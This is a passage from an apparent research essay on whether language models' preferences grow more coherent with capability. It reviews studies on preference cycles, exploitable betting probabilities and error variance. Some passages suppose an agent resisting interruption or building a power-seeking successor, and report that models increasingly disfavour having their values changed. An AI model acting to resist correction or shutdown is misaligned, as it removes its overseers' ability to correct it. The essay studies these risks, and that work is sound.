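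This is a good objection to calling the rule a requirement of rationality, but it does much less to show that AI systems will develop complete preferences. A developer only needs an agent that follows the rule, and could enforce it with a filter that records rejected offers. Memory is the more serious problem for AI. A copy that starts each session afresh could swap an apple for an orange today, then trade the orange and one cent for an apple tomorrow, with no record that it had already had an apple for free. The rule would also stop the original fruit cycle, but only by making the agent act against its preferences. After swapping an apple for a quince, the agent would have to refuse to trade the quince for a pear, which it prefers, because it had given up an apple, which it prefers to the pear. An agent whose preferences are coherent apart from some gaps faces no such conflict. Repairs could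 therefore remove cycles and still leave gaps, including any that help an agent to accept shutdown.

### Coherence outside the model

Some people who debate the risks of advanced AI suggest that the process that completes a task will be coherent, even if the model inside it remains inconsistent. They argue that a process carrying out a long and complicated job must keep thousands of actions directed at the same result, wherever that consistency comes from.

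Many repairs fit this description. A model with cyclic preferences can propose trades while a calculator works out the prices, a ledger records past holdings and a filter blocks losing sequences. The developer watches the accounts and patches what the tools miss. The whole system would be hard to exploit. Similarly, loss-making weeks largely disappeared from Anthropic's office shop after its agent got better records and procedures. If someone moved the same model to a product without those tools, swindlers could exploit its cyclic preferences again.

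This arrangement could be good for corrigibility. If the tools and the people supply the consistency, the people can change it, and the model needs no overall goal of its own to protect. But a long-running agent might also carry a goal from step to step in its notes and plans, and resist interruption for the length of the run, even if its parameters contain no single goal. An agent with conflicting drives might also build a successor with one simple purpose, such as keeping the original safe and powerful. One sceptic thinks that agents running far longer than they did in training are just as likely to wander off course. Evaluators who test a model by itself would miss coherence that arises in the larger process, and those who test a finished product may mistake consistency supplied by its tools for the model's own.

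## Are trained models becoming more coherent?

If training and repairs push models towards coherence, more thoroughly trained models should contradict themselves less, and the best models should contradict themselves less than people do. The improvement should be largest where incoherence lowers a training score or bothers users, as it does on questions of fact. It should be smallest where nobody scores the conflict, such as when a model gives inconsistent opinions on matters of taste in separate answers. If the pressure is weak, models may stay about as inconsistent as the people whose text they learned from.

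In measurements of released models, the more capable ones tend to have fewer cycles in their preferences, but their answers still change with wording, order and irrelevant detail.

### Cycles among preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model that chose at random would form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of groups of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The share of cycles fell steeply as models' scores on a broad knowledge test rose, and was below 1% for the largest models.

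Mazeika and colleagues also tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x about 84% of the time. This description fitted larger models better, and they also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected-utility maximizer would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

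Mazeika and colleagues' method hides some incoherence. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent when it is responding to the order of the options, which is irrelevant. Larger models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of more complete preferences, but the models had to answer A or B and so could not express a preferential gap.

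These models' answers had no consequences for them. But Wang and colleagues mapped the task preferences of 20 models and made each model start on the task it chose. On questions from Quora, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Squaring this gives 0.45, so differences in capability account for about 45% of the variation between models in how often cycles occur.

Part of this trend comes from weaker models that favour whichever option appears first, or whichever appears second. The order was random, so such a model forms cycles as often as one that guesses. Without the most biased models, the correlation on Quora questions was −0.60. On professional tasks it was only −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because a choice that depends on order is incoherent whatever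 the cause. The full results are a reasonable measure of how coherent a model is, but they don't show whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences or have just stopped favouring a position.

Cycles can also become rarer without any change in a model's ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. If it makes each choice once, the three choices form a cycle 22% of the time. If the probabilities rise to 90%, 90% and 95%, the cycle rate falls to 5%, although the ranking is the same. Wang and colleagues found that preferences got stronger with capability, so this probably explains some of the decline.

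### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies. The researchers gave seven open models four sets of 50 items to compare: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a driverless car might have to sacrifice. They repeated each comparison in both orders and with four wordings.

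Suppose a model's choices follow one ranking plus random noise. If it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models violated this rule on all four sets by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

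This is compatible with very few cycles, because the test is stricter than checking for cycles. In the example, choosing A over C 65% of the time would be a shortfall but not a cycle. The size of the shortfall also varied widely. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B, the typical shortfall beyond what noise would produce was 0.02 percentage points on city populations and 8.6 points on moral dilemmas.

All seven models were more consistent about cities than about moral dilemmas, which fits the prediction that coherence should be greatest where training penalizes mistakes. However, most of the models were less consistent about half-lives than about jokes, even though only half-lives have right answers. Consistency seems to depend on whether the model has learned the answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, gave inconsistent answers about the size of Denver, the 19th largest US city. A mixture of rankings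 best explained its choices, with some putting Denver third and another putting it 41st.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model picks up several rankings because it learns from millions of authors who disagree. Suppose a third of writers rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of writers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a model picked a writer at random for each question and gave that writer's answer, its preferences would form a cycle a third of the time, more often than if it guessed. If it always gave the majority's answer, its preferences would always form a cycle, much like those of the company boards that Bales describes.

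A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, with the largest improvement on half-lives and moral dilemmas. But Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models, and noise that affects several comparisons at once could produce a similar pattern.

### Better versions of the same option

A model could rank a fixed list of outcomes well and still become inconsistent when one of them improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used an AI model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model checked them.

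If a model chooses saving a small forest over receiving a kayak, for example, it should also choose saving a larger forest over the kayak. The share of choices that go to the forest should therefore never fall as the forest grows. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with series of seven steps, such as forests of increasing size. Each model compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, which produced 3,000 sequences of seven shares. On average across 16 model configurations, the shares never fell in 59.5% of the sequences.

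This test is demanding because one small dip fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps up the ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of sequences would pass, so most individual steps are probably in order. But the dips do conflict with the models' other answers. When Ajayi and colleagues asked directly which of two rungs was better, the models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time.

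Allowing a model to reason before it answers usually helped:

| Model | Orderly sequences without reasoning | Orderly sequences with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size did not help in the same way. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, reached 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

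However, a model can also pass by ignoring the differences between steps. If it chooses the forest every time, the forest's share of its choices never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average choices hardly changed from one step to the next. With reasoning, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure for any configuration. Reasoning also made reliable trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. This isn't necessarily a fault, since someone may prefer even a small forest to any kayak. But it means that part of the gain from reasoning may come from firmer choices rather than better-ordered values.

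The topic made a large difference. Among configurations with reasoning, 89% of sequences about life and species were orderly, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Without reasoning, the figures were 68% and 38%. This is possibly because writers mostly agree that saving more lives is better but disagree about how much freedom people should have. Ajayi and colleagues point instead to differences in how each model was trained, because different models had trouble with different topics.

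### Probabilities that a bettor can exploit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how incoherent a model's beliefs were by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee, which Andrews also proposed as a training penalty. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events involving the next day's return. They asked each question in a separate session, as might happen if the questions came from different users.

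In one especially incoherent case, the model gave a small fall a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and a small change in either direction 81.67%. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, 78.33%. At these prices, a bettor can buy a third of a $1 ticket on a small fall and a third of one on a small rise from the model for about 26.1 cents in total, then sell it a third of a ticket on a change in either direction for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so the bettor keeps 1.1 cents.

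The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, an agent that assigns a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain loses 10 cents by this measure. Mistral Small 3.2 was about as exploitable as an agent that assigns 70% to each, and GPT-OSS-120B about as exploitable as one that assigns 50.2% to each.

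More accurate models were nearly always more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Their average Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the bettor's profit varied about a hundredfold. A developer who compared these models only by accuracy could therefore miss a very large difference in how exploitable they were.

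Even the best model became less coherent when the questions got more complicated. Adding questions about two stocks together raised the bettor's guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.24 cents, more than the entire profit in the original test. Questions that linked several days also raised the profit. Including a news headline made the model less coherent, although the headline might have helped it forecast.

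Changing details unrelated to returns could raise the profit about tenfold. GPT-OSS-120B would still be much more coherent than the worst models, but ordinary training tends to miss this kind of conflict between contexts.

Advice on how to forecast did not help either. Although giving the model the frequency of past returns in each range made it more coherent, telling it to count those returns itself and then adjust the result using its judgement made it considerably less coherent. It may have counted or adjusted differently in each session, in which case following a sound method was not enough to make its answers agree.

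### Good rankings, bad context

Models are much more coherent when options are easy to compare. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The models had transitive or very nearly transitive preferences, rejected investments that were worse in both respects, and responded smoothly as the numbers changed.

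The models were less reliable when only the presentation changed. Moving an investment to another place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others could do the same. Psychologists call a similar effect in people the decoy effect.

These changes mostly affected the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so they altered the choice only when two investments were almost equally attractive. That limits the harm, but a swindler can look for such cases. If a model slightly prefers whichever fund is listed first, the swindler can list the fund it doesn't hold first, charge a tiny fee to switch, then reverse the list and charge again. The fee has to be smaller than the shift in value that the listing order causes, so each round earns little, but the swindler could repeat the trick across many copies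 of the model.

The contrast with the moral dilemmas is unsurprising, because a simple formula that rewards return and penalizes risk can rank every investment, but no agreed formula ranks an athlete, an executive and an old woman. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Training can therefore instil a well-defined preference when the loss measures it directly.

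### The "hot mess" dispute

A model may also give different answers when it repeats the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail in the same way each time, as they might if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

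The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they used at least 30 attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

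Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

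Critics objected that this measure doesn't capture the kind of coherence that matters in arguments about dangerous AI. A model whose very rare failures are unpredictable scores close to 1, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. Good poker players vary their play on purpose, so variety alone doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal. Critics also doubted that long reasoning causes the variation, because some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible, whichever model is answering.

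The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their claims about alignment had gone too far, and they revised the blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. But they defended the main idea, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce errors but don't specifically try to make the remaining errors consistent. A model that pursues different wrong goals in different runs is less dangerous than one that pursues the same wrong goal every time. They also trust measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems.

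The critics are right that error-incoherence is a poor measure of coherence in the decision theorist's sense. A fruit trader that always goes round the cycle makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though its preferences are as incoherent as possible.

A bettor can still exploit variation between runs by taking opposite sides of a bet with two copies that give different probabilities. The profit depends on the amount of variation, not on its share of the error. Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance normally both fall as models grow. If the error falls from 10 to 4 while the variance falls from 5 to 3, the share due to variance rises from 50% to 75%, even though the answers vary less. Larger models can therefore become harder to exploit in this way while their error-incoherence rises.

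### Comparisons with people

None of these studies gives individual people the same tests as the models, so they can't show whether models have passed the human level. Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models chose rationally in a few budgeting problems. These problems most resemble the task on which Dutch adults averaged 0.88 on Afriat's index, where a model that made no inconsistent choices would score 1. But budgeting problems, like the choice between investments, are among the easiest tests for a model to pass.

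Chawla and colleagues estimated how many different rankings each model's answers to the moral dilemmas contained, giving less weight to minor rankings. They did the same for answers pooled from many people, which contained the equivalent of 2.6 rankings. Gemma 4 31B's answers contained only one, but four of the seven models had more than the human pool, including DeepSeek-R1 14B with 4.9.

One person presumably has fewer rankings than a crowd, so some of these models may well be less coherent about moral dilemmas than a typical person. But the human data were much sparser, so some human rankings could have gone undetected. The estimate also misses other kinds of inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B was estimated to have only one ranking, but its choices departed from a single noisy ranking by more than chance would explain.

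### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, should reveal more about the effect of training. Ajayi and colleagues did this for GLM-4.5 and found that 10.1% of the base model's sequences were orderly, compared with 79.5% after post-training, or 70.7% with reasoning.

Most of that gap may come from how the researchers scored the base model. They read its probabilities directly, so a fall from 0.801 to 0.800 would count as a dip. The finished model answered each question 20 times, which would rarely reveal such a small difference. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the base model scored 0.964 and the finished model 0.957, where 1 means that an orderly sequence fits the choices perfectly. However, the step on the ladder predicted the base model's choices less well than it predicted most other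 models' choices. It is therefore unclear how much post-training improved GLM-4.5's ranking.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made a much broader comparison, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to test how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models predicted responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions. But the difference grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

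Experiments on reasoning showed one of the largest differences. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They cite earlier work that found human-like biases in early language models and more rational behaviour in newer ones. We would expect roughly this pattern if training for correct answers puts pressure on models to be coherent and text prediction does not.

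But a post-trained model could fit human responses worse without being more coherent, because it could have acquired odd habits of its own. Binz and colleagues tested whether these models had merely become less random and found that this could not fully explain the worse fit. Fine-tuning can also make a model more like people. After researchers trained a model on people's choices, it became better at predicting people's behaviour in new experiments, presumably including their inconsistencies.

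### Why capability is a poor stand-in for training pressure

Most of the evidence that coherence is rising compares different models, not one model at successive stages of training. A more capable model has usually learned from more text, has more parameters and has gone through more reinforcement learning, and it also understands the questions better. Any of these could reduce contradictions, and a correlation with capability doesn't show which one did. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they say they can't tell which preferences come from pretraining. Models from one company also share data and methods, so 20 models provide fewer than 20 independent tests. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which may be why GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4.

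A model can become more coherent just by learning more facts, without any pressure on its preferences, because true answers never conflict. That may be why accuracy and coherence went together in Andrews and Sarkar's forecasts. These gains are real, but they don't show that training would remove a cycle among a model's goals, because no fact determines how the goals should be ranked.

Imitation could also account for much of the pattern. If nearly all writers prefer saving ten lives to saving one, a good text predictor will rank those outcomes correctly even if it has never lost anything by ranking them wrongly. Where writers disagree, predicting them well can produce cyclic preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as capability rose, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. We would therefore expect imitation, like training that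 penalizes mistakes, to produce high coherence where writers agree and lower coherence where they disagree.

A clearer test would follow one model through training and change only whether the loss penalizes conflicts between answers. Dragonevskiy did this in small experiments, but no comparable test of a leading model seems to exist.

In one respect, larger models seem to become inconsistent in a more human way. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better, as it tends to for people. On such a curve, the present value of a sum A after t months is

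A / (1 + kt),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.2. The agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only $917 to it today. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth $294 and $306, so it prefers the $1,100. If it uses the same curve a year later, it will change its mind. A trader could charge it a small fee to switch to the later payment, and another fee to switch back when the time comes.

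An expected-utility maximizer with stable preferences would not pay both fees. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays from the present, so they did not observe a reversal. They also left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. Even so, imitation explains the result far more easily than coherence pressure does.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured something closer to corrigibility by asking models to rank futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. The more strongly a larger model held a preference, the more it tended to dislike a future in which that preference had reversed, and this tendency increased with capability. MIRI's argument implies that an agent that coherently pursues its goals would show this tendency, but a model might also learn it from people, who seldom want to give up their deepest values. The models only answered questions about hypothetical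 futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.
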